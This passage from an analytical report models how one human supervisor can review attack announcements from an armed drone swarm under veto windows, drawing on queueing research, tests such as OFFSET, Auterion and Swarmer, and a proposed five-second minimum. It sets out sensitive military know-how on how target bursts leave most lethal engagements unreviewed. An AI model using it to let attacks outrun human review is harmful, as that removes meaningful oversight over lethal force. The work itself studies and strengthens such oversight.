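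Kruk and colleagues cite a related result by Panwar and Towsley for queues with exponential service times, which counts lost customers instead of lost work. In these queues, every waiting announcement has some chance of being finished before it expires, and a busy server finishes announcements at the same average rate whichever one it takes. The server loses capacity only when it runs out of announcements, and taking the most urgent first makes that less likely because the longer-lasting ones can wait.

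Their mathematics also assumes that the server can interrupt a task and resume it without losing time. A person who returns to target A has to rebuild a picture of the scene. If the supervisor in the example had to restart A from the beginning, they would still finish it in time, at 25 seconds, but a second interruption would make them miss the deadline.

Dropping expired announcements matters at least as much as the order in which the supervisor opens announcements. Kruk and colleagues simulated two queues at an offered load of 0.98, with a billion arrivals each. One dropped customers at their deadlines, and the other served everybody to completion. With long deadlines, dropping expired customers reduced the work that missed its deadline by a factor of 40 to 50. The gain is smaller with short windows. In the running example, with random arrivals at 4.8 a minute and exponential review times,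 20% of engagements go without a timely review if the supervisor drops expired announcements at once, compared with 55% if they finish every review regardless.

### How long to look at each target

In practice the supervisor can look longer at one target than at another, although so far we have assumed that they cannot choose the length of a review. The best way to divide their time depends on how accuracy grows with time spent looking.

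In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) assumed that the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve over time, staying low for the first few seconds, then rising steeply and levelling off. Drift diffusion, a psychological model, can produce such a curve. In this model, evidence builds up at a steady average rate with random noise, and the person answers "yes" only if the evidence has passed a threshold by the time they must decide.

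For *N* identical tasks and a total time *T*, they proved that the best policy picks some number of tasks *m*, gives each of them *T*/*m* seconds and gives the rest nothing. If *f*(*t*) is the chance of a correct decision after *t* seconds, the best *m* is the one that makes *m* · *f*(*T*/*m*) largest. In their example, an operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the curve is

*f*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(5 − *t*))

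which reaches 50% at 5 seconds. The operator should drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. That yields 3.7 correct decisions on average, while 3 seconds for each of the ten would yield 1.2.

The same calculation applies to a burst of 12 announcements with 30-second windows, if *f*(*t*) is the chance that a look of *t* seconds leads the supervisor to veto a target that should be spared. The curve is illustrative, not measured:

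| Targets reviewed | Time for each | Chance of recognising a wrongful attack | Wrongful attacks stopped | Unreviewed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 s | 99% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 7.5 s | 92% | 31% | 67% |
| 5 | 6 s | 73% | 30% | 58% |
| 6 | 5 s | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 | 2.5 s | 8% | 8% | 0% |

A supervisor who glances at all 12 targets leaves none unreviewed but stops the fewest wrongful attacks. That supervisor would still rank above the one who examined four targets properly if the swarm were judged only by its share of unreviewed targets.

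The result depends on very short looks being nearly useless. Srivastava and colleagues show that if accuracy rises fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, every task should get equal time. With a curve of 1 − *e*^(−*t*/5), for example, 12 looks of 2.5 seconds would stop 39% of the wrongful attacks, while four looks of 7.5 seconds would stop only 26%. A drift diffusion model can produce either shape. If a supervisor needs strong evidence before cancelling an attack, the curve is S-shaped and starts near zero. A supervisor with no leaning either way starts at 50% by guessing and improves fastest in the first moments, but after a very short look would also cancel nearly half of the lawful attacks. The S-shape seems more likely, because under a veto the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor cancels it, but only an experiment with veto decisions could settle this.

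In a second version of the problem, each remaining task loses value *c* for every second it is delayed, so a second spent on the first of ten tasks loses ten times as much value as a second spent on the last. With the curve above and a *c* of 0.02, the operator's best plan under the formula is to skip the first four tasks, spend 6.8 seconds on the fifth and lengthen the looks steadily to 8.9 seconds for the tenth. As the rate of loss rises, the best time for a task shrinks to a critical length and then jumps to zero. On this curve, the critical length is a little under 7 seconds, and a shorter look is never worth starting.

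*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) applies the same idea to software that tells an operator how long to spend on each piece of evidence from a drone. The software weights each task by the importance of its region and treats the task's deadline as a gradual loss of value. But a decision in a veto window keeps its full value until the window closes and is worth nothing afterwards, so the version with a fixed total time is the better model of a burst.

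When announcements arrive in a steady stream, the supervisor can use the length of the queue to decide how long to look at each one. Glazebrook and Punton (2008), in *Dynamic Policies for Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems*, studied a server who must decide in advance how long to spend on each task, without knowing when the waiting tasks will disappear. One of their motivating examples is a sensor that classifies ships as hostile or harmless. A longer look makes a correct answer more likely but lets other ships through unclassified. Their best policies shorten the service time as the queue grows. In one case, where tasks needed 6.7 time units on average and arrived every 4, the allotted time fell from 6.8 units with one task present to 4.8 with ten.

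The gain from this flexibility was small. In that case the server completed 23.1% of tasks successfully, compared with 21.8% when it used a single well-chosen time for every task. The largest relative gap was in a case where every policy did badly, and the server completed 7.4% of tasks under the flexible policy and 6.8% under the fixed time. A designer could therefore give supervisors one recommended review time and lose little, provided that the time suits the load.

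### Second looks

A supervisor who is unsure about a target might set it aside and return to it later. *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks* (Bertuccelli and Cummings, 2012) adds this option to a queueing model. Abandoned tasks go into a separate pool, and the operator may or may not take them up again.

An experiment tested the option on 36 people, who each supervised six simulated drones and searched aerial photographs for objects such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad. A new target appeared every 30 seconds on average. Each person completed three 20-minute sessions. In one, they had to commit to an answer before moving on. In another, they could put an image aside at any time, and a message suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In the third, the software removed the image after 25 seconds whether or not they agreed.

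| Session | Correct detections | Mean search time |
|---|---|---|
| No second look | 73% | 21.8 s |
| Suggested after 25 s | 80% | 19.8 s |
| Forced after 25 s | 78% | 18.9 s |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. The share of all possible targets that people found did not improve, and people who took more second looks found fewer of them (a correlation of −0.71). Returning to old images left less time for new ones.

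The error rate rose from 23% on the first look to 42% on the second and 63% on the third. This is probably partly selection, because people put aside the difficult images and answered the easy ones straight away. But people also saw the same picture each time, and Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest that they answered wrongly to avoid searching it again. They conclude that the main benefit of the option to look again was being able to leave a hard image, which is also the benefit of skipping in a queue with deadlines.

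People did not always use that freedom. In the forced sessions, the software removed 274 of the 428 images put aside, and ten of the 36 people never put one aside voluntarily. A supervisor may likewise keep considering a doubtful target while the windows for other targets close, so a rule that depends on skipping may need a prompt or an automatic cut-off.

In earlier data from the same simulator, Bertuccelli and Cummings found that accuracy fell as search time increased, whereas Srivastava and colleagues assume that it rises. Both can be true, because more time may help with any one image while people search longest on the hard ones. A log of review times and errors would show accuracy falling with time even if more time helped with every image, so it would be a poor basis for choosing a cut-off. To measure whether more time helps, researchers would have to interrupt people at times chosen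 in advance.

In the experiment, the drones circled until the operator was ready. After an operator set an image aside, it was unavailable for 15 seconds, so an operator who had searched it for the full 25 seconds could not look again until 40 seconds after the first look began. A 30-second veto window would have closed by then. To allow second looks with a veto window, the drone would have to hold its attack while the target was set aside, which amounts to management by consent for that target.

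Repeated work can also overload a queue. In the model by Gaver and Jacobs, the server may misidentify a task's type, and it serves the task again if a check suggests the first attempt failed. In one set of runs, the mean deadline was at least ten times as long as a single attempt. A server that always identified tasks correctly completed 76% of them if it accepted everything, and 79% if it refused tasks whose deadlines would pass while they waited. When the server identified only half of the tasks correctly, it completed 53% with refusals. Without refusals it completed none, because the repeated attempts raised the load above 1 and the backlog grew until no task could reach the server in time.

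### The riskiest targets first

If the supervisor can review only three of the 12 targets, it would help to pick those most likely to be mistakes. The drones could attach a risk score to each announcement, and the console could list the highest scores first. Nine of the 12 engagements in the burst (75%) would still go unreviewed, but they would be those with the lowest scores.

Gaver and colleagues tested a similar rule, although they ranked tasks by a known reward for success and not by an estimated risk. At each step their server picks the task and the service time that earn the most reward in proportion to the reward at stake, including what it would lose from waiting tasks in the meantime. In one series of simulations, the quicker type of task was worth three times as much as the slower type:

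| Offered load | Reward earned in order of arrival | Reward earned by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 21% | 26% |
| 8 | 9% | 18% |

Ranking made no difference at low load, when the server could attend to most tasks anyway, and doubled the reward at a load of 8. When the slower type of task was the valuable one, ranking raised the reward at that load only from 13% to 14%. A swarm may be closer to this second case, because a target that is likely to be a mistake is probably also hard to judge. If the three riskiest targets took 15 seconds each instead of 10, the supervisor would finish two of them, and the unreviewed share would rise to 83%.

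The reward in these simulations is a fact about the task, whereas a risk score is the machine's own estimate of its errors. Suppose again that the supervisor recognises nine out of ten targets that should be spared. The number of wrongful attacks they stop then depends on how often such targets are among the three they open:

| Risk scores | Chance that a wrongful target is among the three | Wrongful attacks stopped |
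|---|---|---|
| Usually high for real mistakes | 75% | 68% |
| Unrelated to real mistakes | 25% | 22% |
| Usually low for real mistakes | 10% | 9% |

The last row describes a drone that is highly confident in wrong identifications. If it mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher and reports near-certainty, that announcement goes to the bottom of the list, and the supervisor would have done better to open announcements at random. The percentages are invented, but the danger exists whenever the same software both identifies the target and estimates the risk. Scores based on other information, such as the distance to a hospital or the presence of the supervisor's own troops, would be less likely to share the error.

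The supervisor could also use one of the three reviews on a target chosen at random from the rest. This gives up some of the benefit of good scores, but over many bursts it shows how often the low-scoring targets are mistakes. Without this sample, nobody reviews the low-scoring targets before the attack, so the log contains no evidence about whether the scores are reliable.

### A second supervisor

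Better ordering cannot let one supervisor finish more reviews than they have time for, but adding supervisors can raise the total. Suppose announcements arrive at random at an average of 12 a minute, review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, and a review counts if it starts within 30 seconds of the announcement. One supervisor loses 50.6% of the announcements. Two supervisors lose 20% if each receives half the announcements in a separate queue, or 11.8% if both take the next announcement from a shared queue.

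Sharing one queue helps because, with separate queues, one supervisor may be idle while windows close on the other's screen. Under a strict veto window, the loss is 51.3% with one supervisor and 25% with two working from separate queues. Sharing a queue would lower it further.

If announcements arrive at random, a third person in the shared queue would reduce the loss under the start rule from 11.8% to 0.7%. But in a burst of 12 with fixed review times, two supervisors finish six reviews and three finish nine, leaving 50% and 25% of the engagements unreviewed. Reviewing every target takes four people for a burst of 12, eight for 24 and 34 for 100, and most of them would have nothing to do between bursts.

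Sharing a queue is especially useful when several swarms are in action. If two swarms each have their own supervisor and one swarm announces 12 attacks while the other is quiet, nine go unreviewed. With a shared queue, the idle supervisor can review three more, leaving six unreviewed. The console has to lock each announcement once someone opens it, or both supervisors may examine the same target. The second supervisor would also need to know the first swarm's mission and surroundings well enough to judge its targets, and learning them during the window would leave less time for review.

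A commander might instead want two people to examine each target, with either of them able to veto. If each recognises nine out of ten wrongful attacks and their errors are independent, together they recognise 99%. But in a burst of 12, they would review only three targets and stop about 25% of the wrongful attacks. If they worked on different targets, they would review six and stop 45%.

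## What tested swarms ask of one operator

To apply the queue to a real swarm, an analyst would need to know how many drones one person commands, how many attacks coincide and what that person does before each attack. Public accounts of recent tests and operations give partial answers:

| Effort | Vehicles per operator | Attacks at once | Operator's part | Veto window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, US field exercise, 2021 | about 100, some simulated | not reported | orders groups of vehicles | none described |
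| Auterion, US live-fire test, 2026 | 3 | 3 | assigns objectives, authorizes attacks | none described |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, US contest, 2026 | not stated | not stated | gives orders in plain language | none described |
| Swarmer, Ukraine, in combat | usually 3, up to 8 | usually 2 drones on one trench | sets a search area, orders the attack | none described |
| RACER, US ground-vehicle test | 4 | 1, simulated | approves each attack | none; vehicles wait |

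None of these accounts describes a veto window for individual attacks, so the 30 seconds in the running example remains an assumption.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The most detailed evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested large swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's swarm commander at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the vehicles in a model of the town, and mostly issued orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, and started the stages of a prewritten mission plan.

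Two people who had helped develop the system took turns as commander. The workload data cover twelve shifts. Rain moved four of them to a hotel conference room, where they used only simulated vehicles. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles and later 30 simulated ones, and sent out 103 different vehicles. The largest swarm, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders. The team had designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), but its fleet at the exercise totaled 183.

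Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The score combined cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual workload. Software estimated most of these from a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. The noise meter failed during every shift, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. They could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft.

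Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload. The proportion was 16% during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles but was struggling with a failing mobile network.

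Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. That seems fair for the work these commanders did, though there were only two of them and both were unusually expert, having helped develop the system. They also had help. Other team members swapped batteries and watched for safety problems, and one told the commander which tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its swarm commander followed events without directly commanding the swarm, while a separate operator turned the mission plan into tactics and a "health engineer" watched the network and the vehicles.

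### What reached the OFFSET commander

The headset alerted the commander to hazards, disabled vehicles and failed tactics. Vehicles often blocked one another after a mass launch, and the commander could step in if they did not clear the blockage themselves. The commander's colleagues also asked questions and passed on instructions. Adams et al. describe no request to approve or veto an individual attack.

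Identifying the targets would have taken little judgement anyway. DARPA used printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent hostile fighters, explosives, non-combatants and other items. A vehicle's software read the number on a tag and looked up what it represented, which triggered the vehicle's response. The commander sometimes sent vehicles to disable a particular hostile tag over Bluetooth at close range, but never had to decide from a blurred image whether someone was a fighter. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload.

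The low scores therefore aren't evidence that a commander could have reviewed individual attacks, because the exercise didn't include that task. Even if it had, the scores might not have reflected how hard the task was. Examining a target is largely visual work, and the visual part of the score stayed the same however hard the commander was looking. Attacks that go ahead unreviewed also add no work, so a burst of 100 announcements would keep the supervisor no busier than a burst of 12.

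A burst is also short compared with a shift. Each workload estimate drew on about 30 seconds of data, so a 30-second burst would affect roughly 12 of the 1,440 estimates in a two-hour shift. Even if all 12 showed overload, they would be only 0.8% of the total, while nine of the 12 attacks in the burst could have gone ahead unreviewed. The commanders' own ratings would be even less likely to show the overload, because an experimenter asked for them only about every ten minutes.

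The commanders' comments are more informative about work on single items. When they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles for a tactic, they had to pick them one by one. One commander felt "red lined" when this went on continuously. A commander also called the task tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything at a higher level. Judging targets is a different task, but it also makes the commander deal with items one at a time, which the group orders were meant to avoid.

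Network delays and lost contact would also have interfered with a veto. During one period, position reports reached the commander at least half a minute late. If announcements had been delayed as long and the countdown had started on the drone, a 30-second window would have closed by the time the supervisor saw them. Vehicles inside buildings had no contact, so they could not have sent an announcement or received a veto.

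### Three drones, three targets

On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three armed drones that struck three targets at the same time. Auterion (2026), which supplied the swarm software, states that the operator could "assign objectives and authorize lethal effects". The software handled navigation, kept the drones out of each other's way and guided them onto their targets.

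The word "authorize" suggests that the operator had to consent to a strike rather than veto it, but Auterion doesn't say whether the operator gave one authorization or three, or whether this happened before launch or moments before impact. A single authorization before launch would create no queue, while three separate decisions in the final seconds would create a small one. A 30-second window could then be too short for all three if review times varied. Auterion published no decision times, so the test doesn't show how long a review takes.

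Military observers watched the strike, but the public account of the operator's role comes from Auterion. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, also cites Auterion for the result. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, wants to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, until the enemy has no time to react, but a veto window would lengthen it.

DARPA tested four autonomous ground vehicles at Fort Knox as part of the RACER programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve any engagement. The exercise included one simulated rocket shot.

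### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one operator direct much larger and more varied fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a prize contest for the software on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with up to $100 million available. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the warfare group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to act faster so as to overwhelm adversaries.

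Press reports suggest the contest extends to attacks. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, with target acquisition and engagement in the later ones. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) says the goal is swarms that can make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's model would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions in the bids that include it, and would have no authority over targeting.

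The Pentagon's 19 November update emphasised reducing the operator's workload and deploying cheap drones in large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Neither the January announcement nor the accounts of the update give a fleet size, a number of simultaneous attacks or a rule for approving or vetoing them.

According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators are testing the entries live and considering whether each one reduces the operator's workload, and the department plans to publish results after the contest. Workload alone would be a misleading measure for armed swarms. Software that let attacks proceed once the time to respond ran out could seem less demanding than software that held every attack for approval, because the operator would have fewer decisions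 to make. Readers would also need to know how many attacks the operator had examined.

### Small swarms in Ukraine

Ukrainian units already use swarm software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in combat, mostly with a handful of drones. One officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Other units have reportedly used it with eight, and the company has tested it with 25 and planned a test with 100.

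One person operates the drones, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a standard crew of three: a planner, an operator and a navigator. Without Swarmer's software, the same mission takes nine people. The company's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, but that figure doesn't show how many involved a swarm. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, the British defence institute RUSI judges that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and prefers to call current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform".

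Accounts of the operator's decision don't make clear whether a human reviews each target the drones find. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone then finds the target and plots a route, and the others decide exactly when to drop their bombs. But according to Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, an interview with the company, a human makes the final decision to strike. Both could be true if the order to attack counts as the final decision. In that case, the human approves an area and a kind of target, and perhaps nobody examines what the drones find there. If the operator instead confirms each target after the drones find it, every target needs a review. Neither account describes a timed veto.

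It is also unclear what would count as one engagement. Each attacking quadcopter can drop 25 small bombs along a trench. A supervisor might treat the whole trench as one target and review two strike drones and their 50 bombs together, or might review each group of people in the trench separately.

### Swarms commanded as groups

Operators in these examples command swarms as groups, so the queue model, which treats engagements singly, may misdescribe their work. Julie Adams, speaking to Oregon State University, compared the OFFSET commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. On 16 November, the commander prepared a single tactic for nearly sixty vehicles, which shows that the number of plays does not have to grow with the number of drones.

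A swarm may not make separate attack decisions to announce. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, explains in *Whose Decision Was It?* that engineers and commanders choose in advance how the drones' individual readings combine into one action. In one arrangement, a small group attacks only when every member's threshold is met, so eight drones could produce one announcement.

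Interrupting one drone could also affect the rest. A swarm tends to settle into a stable pattern over time, and Kolling (2017) notes that an operator's input can disturb this process. If the operator vetoes one attack, the other drones might change their plans, which could make some announcements still waiting for review out of date.

The objection is right about how operators command most of the swarms described here, so the queue should not be used to predict those operators' workload. It still shows how much time a human would need to examine every target. If each of the sixty vehicles in that OFFSET tactic found a separate target, reviewing them at 10 seconds each would take 10 minutes. If all sixty announced attacks at once with a 30-second veto window, 57 (95%) would go ahead unreviewed. The commander could issue the original order in moments because it did not require those sixty judgements.

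Reviewing targets in groups could reduce the operator's workload, but a single decision may cover a target that should be spared, such as an ambulance in a convoy. The OFFSET display grouped vehicles by shared tactic, so vehicles in one group could find a hostile tag on one wall of a building and a non-combatant tag on another.

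## The proposed five-second minimum and the time one review takes

Public accounts of tested swarms don't mention a veto window, but in April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. One review in the running example takes 10 seconds, twice that minimum. How much the minimum protects depends on how long a review takes and how many announcements share the same 5 seconds.

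### Consent, veto or both

The proposal has two exceptions. An operational commander could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI doesn't specify how long a waiver lasts or how many engagements it covers. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI's companion article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. The minimum would cover lethal decisions about people and platforms when time is not critical, so it would normally apply to a swarm hunting trucks.

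The proposal's wording fits both consent and veto. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default and defines it as operation in which the machine stops and waits for approval, which is management by consent. But ARI also describes the window as time to intervene or override, which makes sense only if the machine would otherwise go ahead. The companion article's rule is that 5 seconds must pass between a machine's recommendation and the engagement, so a drone that announced an attack, waited 5 seconds for a veto and then fired would comply.

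Under either reading, the 5 seconds run for every target at once. If ten requests for consent arrive together, all ten have met the minimum after 5 seconds, and the operator can then approve them as fast as he or she can press a button. Under a veto, every attack the operator has not cancelled begins at that moment. A statute would therefore have to state what happens when the operator does nothing.

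### Where the three and seven seconds come from

ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, that their awareness keeps improving until about 7 seconds, and that more time then adds little. Because little research exists on weapons, it relies on research about drivers who take back control from an automated car, which the companion article calls a close civilian analogue.

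The main source is an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, with 34 young drivers at an engineering university. Each watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road, with no time limit, and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast. Different judgements stopped improving at different times:

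| Judgement | Clip length after which accuracy stopped improving significantly |
|---|---|
| Lane of each car | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Position of each car | 12 s |
| Relative speed | none; still improving at 20 s |

The 7-second figure is therefore how long people took to count cars. The origin of the 3-second figure is less clear. It matches the result for lanes and the shortest time in a pilot study, in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. In that study, 12 seconds were generally enough. Neither result shows that awareness is impossible in less than 3 seconds.

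Applying these times to targeting is a large extrapolation, because participants only reproduced a scene and never had to decide what it meant or what to do about it. A supervisor has to judge whether a truck carries soldiers or flour, and may need to see which way it is heading. Judging its heading is closer to the slower task of judging speed than to counting. Lu and colleagues warn that their times may be too short even for driving, because participants were alert and knew what they would have to report. They recommend no single lead time because the time needed depends so much on the traffic. Participants' sense of having had enough time did not predict their accuracy, so asking supervisors whether a window feels long enough may be a poor way to set it.

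The companion article bases its upper limit on a Canadian report, Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). Volunteers played a soldier at a checkpoint, where figures appeared one at a time, and shot at those they took for enemies. They could call up a map of friendly soldiers' positions. When the map lagged by 10 seconds, they shot significantly more friendly soldiers, whether or not they knew about the lag. ARI treats 10 seconds as the point beyond which waiting does real harm.

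But the 10 seconds were the age of the map, not the time volunteers had to decide. Bryant and Smith call the delay somewhat arbitrary. They didn't analyse response times because they couldn't tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure, so their report gives neither a review time nor a limit on one. It does suggest that outdated pictures could be a danger in a queue. If the console shows a still picture taken when the drone announced its attack, the third target in a burst is 20 seconds out of date when the supervisor opens it. A live view would solve this only if the radio link could carry it.

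### How long one review might take

The available figures come from related tasks and vary widely, and none of these experiments timed a person deciding whether to veto an attack. Eriksson and Stanton, as summarised by Claims Journal (2017), found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. They concluded that designers should accommodate the whole range, not the average. In research that Lu and colleagues review, few drivers handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, and drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they were already driving. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) later put the time that visually distracted drivers need to regain awareness at about 7 seconds.

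Searching an aerial image is closer to a veto review. Searches averaged 19 to 22 seconds in Bertuccelli and Cummings's study and 24 to 28 seconds in Nehme's online game. A review might be quicker because a drone could centre the picture on its target, but a fighter is harder to recognise than a helipad.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure is some officers' account of what they did and doesn't establish how long a sound review takes. The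 officers were also approving attacks rather than working against a countdown.

Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second. They found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they could look as long as they liked. A glance evidently helps an expert who knows what to look for, which weakens the assumption that very short looks are nearly useless. The advice to drop some targets and examine others properly rests on that assumption. However, the figures don't include false alarms, and extra time helped most with the subtle cancers. A supervisor's difficult cases, such as a military ambulance in a convoy, are probably subtle too.

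A 3-second review therefore seems optimistic for anything but a plain scene. Seven seconds is conceivable for a simple judgement, but 20 seconds is closer to the time people have taken to review images.

### Ten announcements in five seconds

If a review takes 3 seconds, the supervisor can finish only one in a 5-second window. By the burst formula, nine attacks in a burst of ten then go ahead unreviewed, although each meets the proposed minimum. If a review takes 7 seconds, the supervisor can't finish any, even when only one drone announces an attack.

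| Review time | Unreviewed share of ten, 5-second window | Unreviewed share of ten, 30-second window | Window needed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90% | 0% | 30 s |
| 7 s | 100% | 60% | 70 s |
| 10 s | 100% | 70% | 100 s |
| 20 s | 100% | 90% | 200 s |

These results are slightly less severe if review times vary randomly. If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 7 seconds, the supervisor finishes about half the reviews in time when announcements come singly and far apart, and about 7% when ten arrive at once.

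If a person needs at least 3 seconds to grasp a situation, as ARI's evidence suggests, a 5-second window is long enough for one target. Two simultaneous announcements leave 2.5 seconds each, and ten leave half a second each. To preserve 3 seconds per target, a statutory minimum would have to grow by 3 seconds with each additional simultaneous announcement. In a steady stream of more than 20 announcements a minute, no window would be long enough, because announcements would arrive faster than the supervisor could review them (an offered load above 1).

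### Rules that would bind the queue

A law or a weapon's specification could control the queue directly. Suppose 12 announcements arrive together, each review takes exactly 10 seconds and the window is 30 seconds. The table compares four additional rules. The delay starts at the 30-second mark, when each attack would otherwise take place.

| Rule | Attacks without a finished review | Last attack | Average delay | If the supervisor never looks |
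|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second window only | 9 | 30 s | none | all 12 go ahead |
| Clock starts when the supervisor opens the item | 0 | 140 s | 55 s | none goes ahead |
| At most three undecided announcements at a time | 0 | 120 s | 38 s | all 12 go ahead |
| Window grows with place in the queue | 0 | 120 s | 38 s | all 12 go ahead |
| Unopened items hold fire | 0 | 30 s | none, but nine attacks don't happen | none goes ahead |

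If the clock starts when the supervisor opens an item, waiting in the queue no longer uses up the window. The law would have to specify this, because if the clock started when an item appeared in a list, all 12 clocks would start together as before. With the proposed 5-second minimum and 3-second reviews, ten attacks would be spread over 32 seconds instead of all coming after 5 seconds. But with 7-second reviews, every window would still close before the review ended, so the minimum has to be longer than one review.

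A cap limits how many announcements can await a decision at once. With a cap of three, the fourth drone may not announce its attack until the supervisor has decided on one of the first three or one of their windows has closed. The right cap is the number of reviews that fit into the window, less some margin. Attacks still proceed unless the supervisor vetoes them, so if the supervisor has left the room, three windows expire every 30 seconds and the swarm finishes all 12 attacks within two minutes. A designer could prevent that by having the software hold all further announcements once one has expired without a decision.

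The third rule gives the first three announcements 30 seconds, the fourth 40, and so on up to 120 for the twelfth. The attacks then follow the same schedule as under the cap, but the rule is more sensitive to slow reviews. If reviews take 15 seconds instead of 10 and the supervisor works in order, the cap leaves four of the 12 attacks unreviewed, while the growing windows leave ten because the supervisor falls behind after the second review and never catches up. Allowing 15 seconds per place in the queue would prevent this, and the last attack would then come after three minutes.

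Under these three rules, announcements wait for review instead of going unreviewed. If they keep arriving faster than the supervisor can review them, the wait grows, as it does when each engagement needs human consent, until a commander gives up some targets.

Under the hold-fire default, three attacks take place on time, and the other nine drones automatically stand down or announce again. But the default would not stop an attack that the supervisor has only half reviewed, which is the case for most attacks when announcements come 5 seconds apart and the supervisor takes them in order.

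Both this default and the clock that starts when the supervisor opens an item turn the veto partly into a consent requirement. A drone may not attack until the supervisor has opened the item, but it may attack if the supervisor then does not respond. Full consent would require the drone to hold fire until the supervisor has finished the review and approved the attack.

A default is safe only if operators know which action removes it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet. ARI recounts that the US Army then kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the order triggered an automatic engagement that shot down a second friendly aircraft. If opening an announcement starts the countdown, a supervisor who opens one just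 to see what it is likewise removes the default without meaning to.

### The floor and the military case against it

ARI calls time necessary but insufficient for a meaningful decision, and also asks for training and for displays that show the basis of a recommendation. In the companion article, the 5-second minimum is "a floor, not a ceiling", and the armed services could require more time where there are many civilians or the targets are ambiguous. The minimum would also require anyone who wants to remove the human to justify doing so.

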